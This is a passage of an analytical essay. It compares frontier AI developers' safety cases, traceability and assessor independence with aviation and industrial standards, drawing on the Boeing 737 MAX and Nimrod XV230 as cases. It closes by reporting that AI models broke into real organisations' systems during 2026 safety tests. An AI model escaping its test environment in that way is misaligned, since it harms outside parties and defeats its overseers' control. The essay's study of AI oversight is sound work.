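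Tracing code back up to the requirements exposes code that has no corresponding requirement. Suppose a programmer added a line, not based on any requirement, that silences the alarm while the cargo door is open, to avoid false alarms on the ground. A faulty door sensor could then silence the alarm in flight. Rushby explains that engineers catch such lines in the most critical software by writing tests from the requirements and measuring how much of the code those tests reach. If the tests cover every requirement but never reach a line, either the line shouldn't be there or a requirement is missing.

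The links also show what a change affects. Suppose the airline installs new detectors that report 20 times a second. The count now reaches 30 after 1.5 seconds, so a puff of dust might set off the alarm. The old test would still pass because it counts readings, not seconds. An engineer who follows the links from the detector's reading rate will find the requirement, the code and the test that need to change.

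Some requirements arise only during design. The programmers may find that the software has to ignore the detectors for ten seconds while they warm up. Under DO-178C, they must report such a "derived" requirement to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft, since a fire could start in those ten seconds.

Traceability has limits even here. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out that software can satisfy all its high-level requirements and still fail to do its job if those requirements are wrong. A smouldering fire whose smoke reaches only one detector would never raise the alarm, even though the software had passed every test in the record. They also found that DO-178C rarely explains why the evidence it calls for is enough.

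Rushby wrote in 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that nobody had attributed an aircraft crash in passenger service to a software error. But he partly credited the industry's safety culture, long experience and slow pace of change. Nobody has isolated how much traceability contributes, so the case for it rests mainly on the kinds of mistake it can reveal.

### Where training breaks the thread

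The hospital in the earlier example uses a model to summarise patient records, with the safety requirement "Every summary shall list all recorded allergies". In an ordinary program, a programmer writes a line that copies the list of allergies, and an assessor can point to it. A model's developer instead trains it on examples. The design determines how the model learns, but what it learns is stored in billions of numbers, called weights, that training sets automatically. No line of code or identifiable group of weights corresponds to the allergy requirement.

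Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, checked neural networks against DO-178C and concluded that a trained model can't meet the standard's traceability objectives. Measuring how much code the tests reach doesn't help either, because the code that runs a neural network is simple arithmetic, and they cite a finding that a single random input can exercise all of it. Testers therefore can't spot an unwanted behaviour in a model by looking for code that no test reached, which is how the line that silenced the fire alarm stood out.

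Tracing also fails on the requirements side. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) note in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that people typically can't break down the requirements for tasks that need neural networks into low-level ones. For example, nobody can list every phrase a nurse might use to record an allergy, such as "came out in hives after penicillin".

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) emphasizes randomness more, because DO-178C assumes that the same input always produces the same output. Randomness seems the lesser problem, because a developer can turn off most of it in a model's answers, and an assessor still wouldn't know which weights caused an omission.

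Developers can still make some links. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), they can trace a requirement to training data, training settings and test cases. The hospital's supplier might link the allergy requirement to 400 training examples and 1,000 test records, of which the model handled 995 correctly. This is evidence about those records, but doesn't establish that the model meets the requirement in general. The supplier could run more tests. It could also narrow the requirement to allergies entered in a particular field, which would make the summaries easier to assure but less useful.

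Fixing the five failures is harder than fixing the fire alarm. Suppose the supplier trains the model on 200 more examples. Missing allergies fall from 5 to 1, but missing doses rise from 2 to 12. Further training can alter any of the weights, so the supplier has no link from the change to the specific tests it needs to repeat. It has to repeat them all, and will still miss changes in behaviour that the tests don't cover.

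Bloomfield and Rushby describe a further check, which they call innocuity. Engineers must show that any part of a system that doesn't come from the requirements can do no unacceptable harm. Their example is a library of mathematical functions, installed whole when the program needs only a few of them. The hospital asked for summaries, but a general-purpose model can also write poems and find security flaws, so almost everything in it is like the unused functions in that library. Capability evaluations do part of this check by testing for dangerous abilities that no customer required, but they cover only the abilities that testers thought to look for.

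However, established practice doesn't require the full thread for all software. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a neural network that stops learning before it enters service could meet every objective for Level D, because that level doesn't include the objectives for low-level requirements. Similarly, *SWE-052*, part of NASA's software handbook, drops the links to design and code for one lower class of software but keeps those to hazards and tests. A broken thread is therefore a serious obstacle to using trained models where a failure could kill, but not a reason to exclude them from every job.

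### Records that training does not rule out

Much of what an assessor would want to trace does not involve a model's weights. Dmitriev and colleagues found that developers could meet the objectives for planning, version control and quality assurance at any level of criticality, because these objectives hardly depend on how the software works.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose a way to trace the decisions people make as they develop neural networks by trial and error. For example, a developer that tries 30 versions of a training process and keeps the 17th can record why it chose that version and which hazard each change was meant to reduce.

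Holloway and Graydon explain that engineers who don't label each version of a product can't tell which version a piece of evidence belongs to. Aircraft developers also control the version of the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, because two versions may produce slightly different programs from the same code. An AI developer could likewise state which version of the model, the safeguards and the instructions each test result applies to. A hospital would then know whether the 995 correct summaries came from the model it is using now.

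Developers can also record why someone accepted a risk. Nothing about neural networks prevented OpenAI from stating in the Codex analysis who decided on the two hazards that still needed management's approval, and why.

AI developers probably keep many such records, since a large training programme would be hard to run without them. But outsiders can't see whether anyone has linked these records to the safety claims.

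### Tests at release and decisions throughout development

Feakins and colleagues make this gap their main criticism of frontier AI safety cases. The papers they surveyed mostly justify releasing a model by showing that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They compare this with an aero engine, where tests such as simulated bird strikes only supplement the decisions its makers took during development.

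The York group gives examples of earlier decisions that belong in the argument. A developer might change the training data or methods to limit what a model learns about weapons. Before building a new kind of model, its managers might consider whether better performance would justify making the model's reasoning harder to read.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a numerical reason why earlier decisions matter. If a system has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another 10,000 is only about one in two. With tests alone, it would take more than 100,000 years to show that an aircraft meets its limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. But if engineers are already 95% confident, from the way they built the system, that it contains no dangerous faults, then after the same 10,000 hours it is likely to run for another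 100,000. That may be enough for a small fleet's first year, and that year's experience helps justify the next.

The calculation supports the York group's view of aircraft, but the comparison with AI is limited. The 95% figure comes from a near-complete understanding of the system, which nobody has of a trained model, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the method applies to AI. Careful decisions in training should still raise an assessor's confidence, though nobody can say by how much.

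The AI researchers have given development some attention. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss it briefly, and that Clymer and colleagues say their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Hilton and colleagues, in work from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a separate safety case for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The York group objects that this splits up steps that affect one another. That seems too harsh, since aircraft makers also assess engines separately and then check how they work in the whole aircraft. A separate safety case for pre-training would be a problem only if nobody then checked how pre-training and the other steps affect one another.

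To keep track of hazards, Feakins and colleagues suggest the hazard log, a running record of the hazards that an organisation must deal with, which engineers can link to a list of actions. They don't work out a log for frontier AI, but one of their examples could serve as an entry:

- The hazard is that a model has learned about chemical or biological weapons from its pre-training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant.
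- The first measure is training on people's ratings of the model's answers, which reduces harmful answers but doesn't eliminate them.
- The second measure is training the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
- The risk owner accepts that training on people's ratings may make the model more inclined to flatter its users.

The last step is incomplete. Flattery is a side effect of one of the measures, but the example omits how much weapons risk remains and who accepts it. A proper log would have a field for each, which would make the omissions easy to notice.

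### Specifications and interpretability as missing links

Developers have two further replies to the complaint that safety claims are not properly linked to requirements and evidence. The first is that they now write requirements for their models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and testers can check a model's answers against them. Outsiders can then tell whether a behaviour was intended, which is an improvement over having no stated requirements.

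A behavioural specification mostly contains what Khlaaf calls system requirements, rather than safety requirements derived from hazards. "Be honest" is a sensible requirement, but a tester can't learn from it that leaving out a penicillin allergy is far worse than leaving out a change of address. NASA wants every software requirement to trace back to its source, which may be a hazard analysis. A developer could do the same by noting beside each rule the harm it is meant to prevent.

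The other reply comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Feakins and colleagues cite researchers who think it could inform a safety case. If researchers found the parts of a model that pick out allergies, the hospital's supplier could check whether those parts were active when a summary left out an allergy. This would restore some of the upward link from a failed test to its cause. To restore the downward link, the researchers would also have to show that those parts respond to every way of recording an allergy and that nothing else in the model overrides them. They would have to check again after each round of training. Interpretability is therefore likely to help diagnose failures well before it can support a claim that a requirement always holds.

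### What an outsider can trace in a 2026 risk report

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a good test of how far an outsider can trace a safety claim, because its claims about misaligned models are numbered and a reader can follow them from the conclusion to the claims supporting it. Anthropic's policy also identifies which executives judge the assessment, a link that the Codex analysis lacked.

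Without a tolerable frequency of harm, however, there is no top-level requirement to trace safety claims back to. The links between requirements and evidence are also incomplete, because the policy doesn't require a report to include a history of how the company made the model. A reader therefore can't count on finding out which training decision was meant to control which threat.

Outsiders can follow some individual improvements quite well. They can trace Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks from its goal to its result, but they cannot show that the result lowers the chance of catastrophe.

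Readers can't fairly expect a public document to show every link between a safety claim and its requirements and evidence. Airline passengers can't read the test records for the fire alarm either. They rely on authority-approved engineers who review the software and its records at set stages of development. Anthropic requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in limited circumstances, so readers have to take the company's word for most of the links they can't see.

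## Developer self-assessment and the requirement of independence

In independent assessment, people who did not build a system, and do not answer to those who did, judge the evidence for its safety. Airline passengers can rely on approved engineers to check the fire alarm's test records partly because those engineers did not write its software. AI developers mostly judge the safety evidence for their own models.

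### Degrees and kinds of independence

The standard IEC 61508 sets out three degrees of independence. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a US government guide that draws on the standard, defines two of them. An independent person is separate from the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. The third degree is an independent organisation, with its own management and resources.

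The minimum depends on the safety integrity level:

| Level | Who may assess the safety function |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Another person |
| SIL 2 | Another person or another department |
| SIL 3 | Another department or another organisation |
| SIL 4 | Another organisation |

Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains that at SIL 2 and SIL 3, the choice of assessor depends on the company and its circumstances. The more independent assessor suits designs that are complex, new, or unlike anything the company has built before. All three conditions apply to a frontier AI model.

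Under these rules, another department could assess the chemical plant's SIL 3 valve. If the dangerous pressure came every year and the valve needed SIL 4, the plant would have to bring in another organisation. IEC 61511, the version for process industries such as chemicals, is less strict. ABB, which makes control systems, points out that it does not tie the assessor's independence to the SIL.

The aircraft software guidelines DO-178C specify which objectives developers must meet with independence. At Level A, the most critical, these are 30 of the 71 objectives. The number falls to 18 at Level B, 5 at Level C and 2 at Level D. For checks on the software, independence means only that the person who checks an item did not make it, so a colleague on the same team can review a programmer's code.

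ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, calls its independent checks confirmation measures. They include reviews of the main safety documents, an audit of the process and an assessment of the safety achieved. For the most critical functions, the assessor must not share management, resources or release authority with the department responsible for the work.

IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Assessors are technically independent if they did not work on the system and form their own view of the problem. They are managerially independent if they choose what to examine and can report their findings without the developer's permission. They are financially independent if the developer does not control their budget. An assessor from another company can still lack managerial and financial independence, for example if the developer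 picks the tests and can cancel the contract after a bad result.

### What independent assessors can catch

*Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, distinguishes assessment from auditing and validation. An auditor checks whether people followed the safety procedures, without judging whether the system is safe. In validation, engineers show that the finished system meets its requirements. An assessor also asks whether those requirements are complete and sufficient, and examines how the validation was done.

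Suppose the plant's designers assumed that dangerous pressure would arise once a decade. The valve fails on 1 demand in 5,000, as specified, so it passes validation, and the designers pass the audit because they followed every procedure. An assessor then checks the basis for the once-a-decade estimate and finds that the operators' logs record a surge every year. The valve needs to be ten times more reliable, but the designers had no reason to check a figure they all believed.

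At the end, according to the 61508 Association, assessors recommend that the company accept the system, accept it with conditions or reject it.

An independent assessor can also guard against wishful interpretation. In the earlier example of an inability argument, a clean result left a 2.4% chance that the model had the dangerous ability anyway. Now suppose the developer's own staff interpret the results, and that they explain away half of the genuine warnings as flukes or faults in the test. They report the ability only 45% of the time when it is there, instead of 90%. With the same starting estimate of 20%, the chance after a clean report is

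(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) = 0.12

or 12%. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Staff who have worked on a model for a year, with a release date approaching, may simply look harder for faults in a bad result than in a good one. Someone who reads only the final report can't tell whether the figure is 2.4% or 12%.

In her 2023 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, Khlaaf objected that the agency's definition of "audit" left out independence, which she considers essential for public trust in the result. She explained that in safety-critical industries, the justification for software usually combines "production excellence", meaning the quality of the design and development, with a thorough examination by independent assessors. A careful developer can supply only the first of these on its own.

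### Who tests, interprets and decides

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, evaluation results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges how capable the model is and how much risk remains after safeguards, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. Leadership makes the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

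Under IEC 61508, the Safety Advisory Group might count as an independent department if its members had no part in building the model. It can't count as an independent organisation, because the leaders it advises also run the company. The board's power to reverse a decision is a stronger check, but it works only if the board learns of a problem in time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a more ambiguous role. Under the policy in force in 2025, the officer approved training and deployment decisions and oversaw how the company carried out the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make risk decisions or challenge them. This matters because someone who shares responsibility for releasing a model cannot assess it independently. In Anthropic's current policy, the officer and the chief executive still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

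When a model exceeds a threshold at Amazon, the team that runs the evaluations reports it to senior leaders, including the head of model development, who needs to know but also has the most to lose from a delay. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that might review its decisions. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders could no longer tell how independent the reviewers were of the people building the models.

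These arrangements add to Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that developers both estimate the risk and accept it, because the people who decide whether to accept the risk also employ those who estimate it. A plant owner employs its risk estimators too, but IEC 61508 also requires an assessor with a specified degree of independence.

### The study of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues found developers vague about risk tolerance, and the same study compares the developers' promises about independent checks. It first appeared in December 2025 and covers every company that had published a framework after pledging to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. On each of the 65 criteria, the researchers gave a framework 0% if it did not mention a practice, 50% if it described the practice with important gaps and 100% if it met the highest standard. They scored "we may" lower than "we will".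 One researcher scored risk governance, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

The researchers then combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. This hypothetical framework, made up entirely of commitments that some company had already published, scored 54%, three times the median of 18%.

The gap is widest for risk governance, which includes oversight and audits, where the median score is 20% and the combination of the best commitments scores 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy much of their risk governance from banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas good methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. If so, the lack of scientific methods is a much better excuse for not having a failure rate than for not having an auditor.

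Few companies had described any internal body that could challenge management:

- Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and the median score was 0%.
- Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit, including OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft did best, with 50%.
- Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored above 25% on having a board committee responsible for risk.
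- None had a central team that coordinated all its work on AI risk.

External audits were more common. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised one every year and scored 90%. Anthropic scored 75% for promising a review about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether it had followed its procedures. In the 61508 Association's terms, that is an audit and not an assessment, because a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run every required test without judging whether the tests were adequate.

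The study has an independence problem of its own, because the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. G42 came third overall and received the highest score for external audits and for having a management risk committee. The researchers disclose the connection and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous. But their colleagues reviewed the scores, which would be the lowest degree of independence under IEC 61508.

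The scores are based on documents, so a company gets no credit for an internal audit team it never mentions but does get credit for promises it breaks. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. A developer could score well on external audits by hiring an auditor who lacked independence, because the criteria cover whether a commitment exists, not its quality. Smaller companies may find it easier to make bold promises because they have fewer dangerous models that would test those promises, which could make the 54% look more achievable than it is.

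Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. This does not undermine the main finding that in 2025 most developers had not told the public who, if anyone, could independently challenge a decision to release a model.

### What outside evaluators can do

Some developers let outsiders test their models before release. Two of the best-known evaluators are METR, a non-profit research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They are more independent in some respects than in others.

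The British institute and METR are both technically independent, since they design their own tests and did not build the models. They are also largely independent of developers financially. The institute is publicly funded, and METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it had accepted free access to models and computing credits.

Outside evaluators are weaker on managerial independence. The developer decides which version of the model they get, how long they have it and what they learn about its training. METR had only a few weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before the company released it in August 2025. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report because the report contained sensitive company information. There can be good reasons for such a check, such as keeping details of a weapon or a security flaw out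 of print, but readers can't know whether it changed the report.

Developers' frameworks did little to protect outside evaluators from such control. Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 companies 0% because none had promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Companies that mentioned outside testing usually kept the decision to themselves. OpenAI would have third parties test its safeguards if it thought this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications.

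Neither METR nor the British institute can stop a release. Assessors in established industries often lack that power too, so its absence matters less than it may seem. The 61508 Association describes them as making recommendations. The rules around a recommendation make it hard to ignore. In the process industries, one assessment is mandatory before a safety system goes into operation, according to Lundteigen's university teaching text, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*. Khlaaf adds that in regulated sectors, an operator may get its licence only once the regulator accepts the safety case.

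AI regulation has begun to include some of these rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a suitable evaluator without finding one. The evaluators can't block a model, but under the AI Act the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. California's SB 53 is weaker on this point because it requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but doesn't require them to use any.

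Embedding evaluators inside a developer would give them more access and time. They could watch a model change during training and question the staff who run the tests. Their independence would depend on details such as who paid them, who could dismiss them and whether they could publish a finding the company disliked. They might also grow close to the people they worked beside, and an assessor who helps a team fix its safety argument can't later judge that argument independently.

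### The reply that the expertise is inside the companies

Developers can reply that outsiders don't know enough to assess frontier models. The people who best understand how to draw out a model's abilities work for the company that trained it, and the company can't safely share its model and the details of its security with everyone who wants to check them.

The earlier example gives this reply some support. Outside testers with less skill or time might find a dangerous ability only half the time, which leaves an 11% chance that the model has the ability despite a clean result. The chance is 12% with skilled insiders who explain away half of their warnings, so replacing them with these outsiders would achieve almost nothing.

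But testing and interpretation are separate jobs. If the skilled insiders run the tests and independent assessors see all the results, including those that staff want to dismiss, the figure could fall towards 2.4%. The assessors would need to know enough to tell a real fault in a test from an excuse, which is easier than designing the test. They would also need the raw records, because a summary may leave out the warnings.

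Established industries divide the work in a similar way. Lundteigen writes that outside companies often assess safety systems. One or two people typically need a few days to prepare and another day or two for the visit. They check samples of the main documents, such as the hazard analysis and the safety requirements, and interview the people responsible, but don't redo the engineers' work. The company that runs the plant still has most of the detailed knowledge of it.

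Assessing a frontier model would take much longer. The plant's assessors have a published standard to check against and safety devices whose failure rates are often known, both of which AI assessors lack. The developer would also first have to produce the documents to be assessed, possibly including the hazard analysis.

Security is a stronger reason to limit outside assessors' access than to refuse it. Assessors can work on the company's premises and computers, under the same restrictions as its staff. This would not suit every assessor, but it answers the claim that only employees can safely see the evidence.

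According to Omron, another maker of industrial controls, a note in IEC 61508 allows a company to use its own specialists where the rules call for an independent organisation, provided they have the right skills and are separate from the main developers in management and other resources. A small company, by contrast, may have to hire outsiders just to find an independent person. Aviation regulators also delegate some certification work to manufacturers' employees.

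The critics cannot fairly demand that every assessor come from outside. Established practice has weak points too. Intertek (2026) is managed separately from the companies whose systems it assesses, but those companies pay it for the assessments, so it is not financially independent of them. The 61508 Association admits that the purpose of these assessments is poorly understood, and notes that two simpler machinery standards don't explicitly require them.

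However, the companies' reply justifies only part of their current practice. It supports having employees run the tests, and perhaps having other employees assess them, but not having those assessors report to the executives who want to release the model. A developer that cannot find a qualified outsider could still set up an assessment team with its own budget, a manager who has no part in the release decision, and direct access to the board.

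## What failures of delegated certification show about voluntary frameworks

American aviation has long used an arrangement much like an internal assessment team. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing pays its representatives, but in this work they are supposed to act for the FAA. They helped certify the Boeing 737 MAX, which first carried passengers in May 2017. Two crashed within the next two years, killing all 346 people on board.

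### How MCAS got its hazard rating

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down needlessly. If the pilots corrected this and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

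Boeing had to rate how severe an unwanted activation would be. The ratings run from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic", and they determine how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training are. Boeing chose "major", which covers failures that make the aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, traced this choice in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) to Boeing's assumption that a crew would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and counter it without exceptional skill.

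The assumption followed FAA guidance, and Boeing had tested the hazard in a flight simulator. But its engineers made the stabiliser move without simulating a sensor fault that could cause the movement. In service, a false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, which crews had to deal with at the same time and the test pilots did not face. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, pilots tested it in the simulator again and the rating stayed the same.

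The NTSB compared the assumption with three real flights. On the first, a Lion Air crew eventually switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The next day, October 29, 2018, another of the airline's crews fought more than 20 MCAS activations in the same aircraft before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched off the motor, but it later came back on, MCAS activated again and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

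Suppose that a false reading sets off MCAS once in a million flight hours (an invented figure). If crews always recover, MCAS causes no crashes. If they fail 1 time in 100, it causes one crash every 100 million hours, ten times the rate regulators tolerate for a catastrophic failure. The accuracy of the rating therefore depended on the assumption about pilots.

### What Boeing's representatives did not pass on

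Boeing had evidence against that assumption. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a 2012 simulator test and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

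The committee's staff give other examples. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training, and a representative agreed. In 2016, a representative asked whether pilots could cope with repeated activations and how faulty sensor data would affect MCAS. Boeing didn't properly address these concerns, and the representative didn't take them to the FAA.

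In March 2016, two Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, though FAA test pilots had flown with it. Courthouse News reported that FAA certification engineers told the transport department's inspector general they were unaware of the change. One engineer who hadn't heard about it recommended handing oversight of MCAS to Boeing, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

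Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room and cut 2,000 hours from one kind of software testing. Boeing paid its representatives, so any who raised a concern would have been slowing down their own employer. In Boeing's own 2016 survey of these representatives, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

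Democratic staff wrote the House report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's senior Republicans were milder in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, saying that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. Both accounts can be right. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the delegation arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

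Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, which would cover a result like the 10-second test. The FAA must approve individual representatives. Before it delegates decisions about certain critical features, it must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind those features. Each change addresses something that went wrong with MCAS. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one about how the rules treat new technology in old designs.

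These failures don't establish that delegation usually fails. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in an exemplary safety record, with about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. It took no position on whether delegation is a good idea, but it warned that complying with every rule does not necessarily make a complex system safe, because the rules may not cover every way its parts can interact.

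### Nimrod XV230 and paper safety

Many of the critics want AI developers to produce proper safety cases. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s, but the safety case missed the hazard that destroyed one of these aircraft.

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe heated to about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew couldn't reach. The fuel and the hot pipe had been close together for decades. Staff had seen leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and had grown used to them.

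BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, drew up the safety case with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, later told an audience of nuclear engineers that the ministry's side signed off the "completed" safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). The writers had not closed or properly mitigated 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. The engineers and crews who worked with the Nimrod every day had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

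Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). He thought military safety cases generally had the same faults. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, and gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones. They set out to argue that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors then checked whether the consultants had followed the process.

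Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". A safety case like the Nimrod's wastes money and, worse, leads people to stop looking for hazards because they believe someone has already dealt with them. The ministry paid several hundred thousand pounds for what he considers the best chance to find the fatal hazard.

In 2001, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already reported much the same complaints about the railways' safety cases. One witness said that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate in the first place.

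The Nimrod had a safety case and a nominally independent adviser, both established practice, so its example is a problem for anyone who thinks AI developers only need to adopt established practice. The critics can fairly say that its safety case failed because the writers and reviewers did the work badly, since a proper safety case, as the critics describe it, could not have left 40% of the risks unresolved. But people can easily produce a bad safety case that looks good, so someone has to be able to tell the difference, and frontier AI has few people who can.

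Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to keep them, make them much shorter, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government's response included a new military aviation authority.

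If a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise records, the hospital is in the position of the air force and the developer is in the position of BAE Systems. His advice on authorship then implies that the hospital should write the safety case, because its nurses know that they record some allergies only in the notes. But the hospital could not do so without information about the model that only the developer has. When a developer uses its own model to write code, it is both manufacturer and operator, and it should involve the programmers who work with the model all day.

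Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers' focus on the moment of release could lead them into paper safety too. They don't accuse the AI researchers of intending this, and they credit them with rigorous tests. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry. Feakins and colleagues report that he would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence, because he thinks writing safety cases is bad for people's reasoning. Haddon-Cave's account of the Nimrod supports Greenblatt's worry, though Haddon-Cave drew a different conclusion.

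### Voluntary frameworks without a regulator

Boeing and the Nimrod team each produced the evidence that others would use to judge their work. Boeing assumed that pilots would react in time, and the Nimrod team assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. Nobody outside properly tested either assumption. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest and face similar pressure to release products before their competitors.

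The failure of self-assessment under a regulator does not necessarily mean that it fails more often without one. Investigators studied these two aircraft because people had died in them, so the cases are evidence of how self-assessment can fail but not of how often it does. Boeing's staff also played down MCAS partly to avoid extra certification work, a motive that a company without a certifier does not have. And airlines bought the MAX with a government certificate, whereas a cautious customer can treat a developer's framework as the company's own opinion.

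The analogy is stronger for what happened after the crashes. Investigators had the flight recorders. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and Boeing could not return it to service without the regulator's approval. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. A voluntary framework gives nobody outside the company powers like these. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the current frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own learning than for holding it accountable to outsiders.

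They also point out that aviation and similar industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Congress passed its certification reform after two crashes. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, there might be no comparable chance to correct the rules before the next one.

The other large difference is who can change the rules. Boeing avoided fitting the MAX with a modern crew-alerting system, but it had to ask the FAA for an exception and argue that the system was impractical and expensive. An AI developer can change its framework without asking anyone. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to distinguish a sensible revision from a lower standard.

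Anthropic made the most important such change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect without the earlier promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reason for the change, that pausing alone might leave the world less safe, has some merit. If its competitors are more careless, stopping could let them take the lead. But Boeing's managers were also worried about a competitor, and an outside rule is most useful in that situation because it binds the competitor too. Unlike Boeing, Anthropic made its change openly, so critics could object, but they could not stop it. A law that fines developers for breaking their own frameworks does not solve this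 problem if a company can remove a promise before it would have to keep it.

### The 2026 test incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during safety tests. Nobody is known to have died, but the incidents are still useful evidence about self-assessment because the developers themselves controlled the step that failed. They had assumed that their test environments were isolated.

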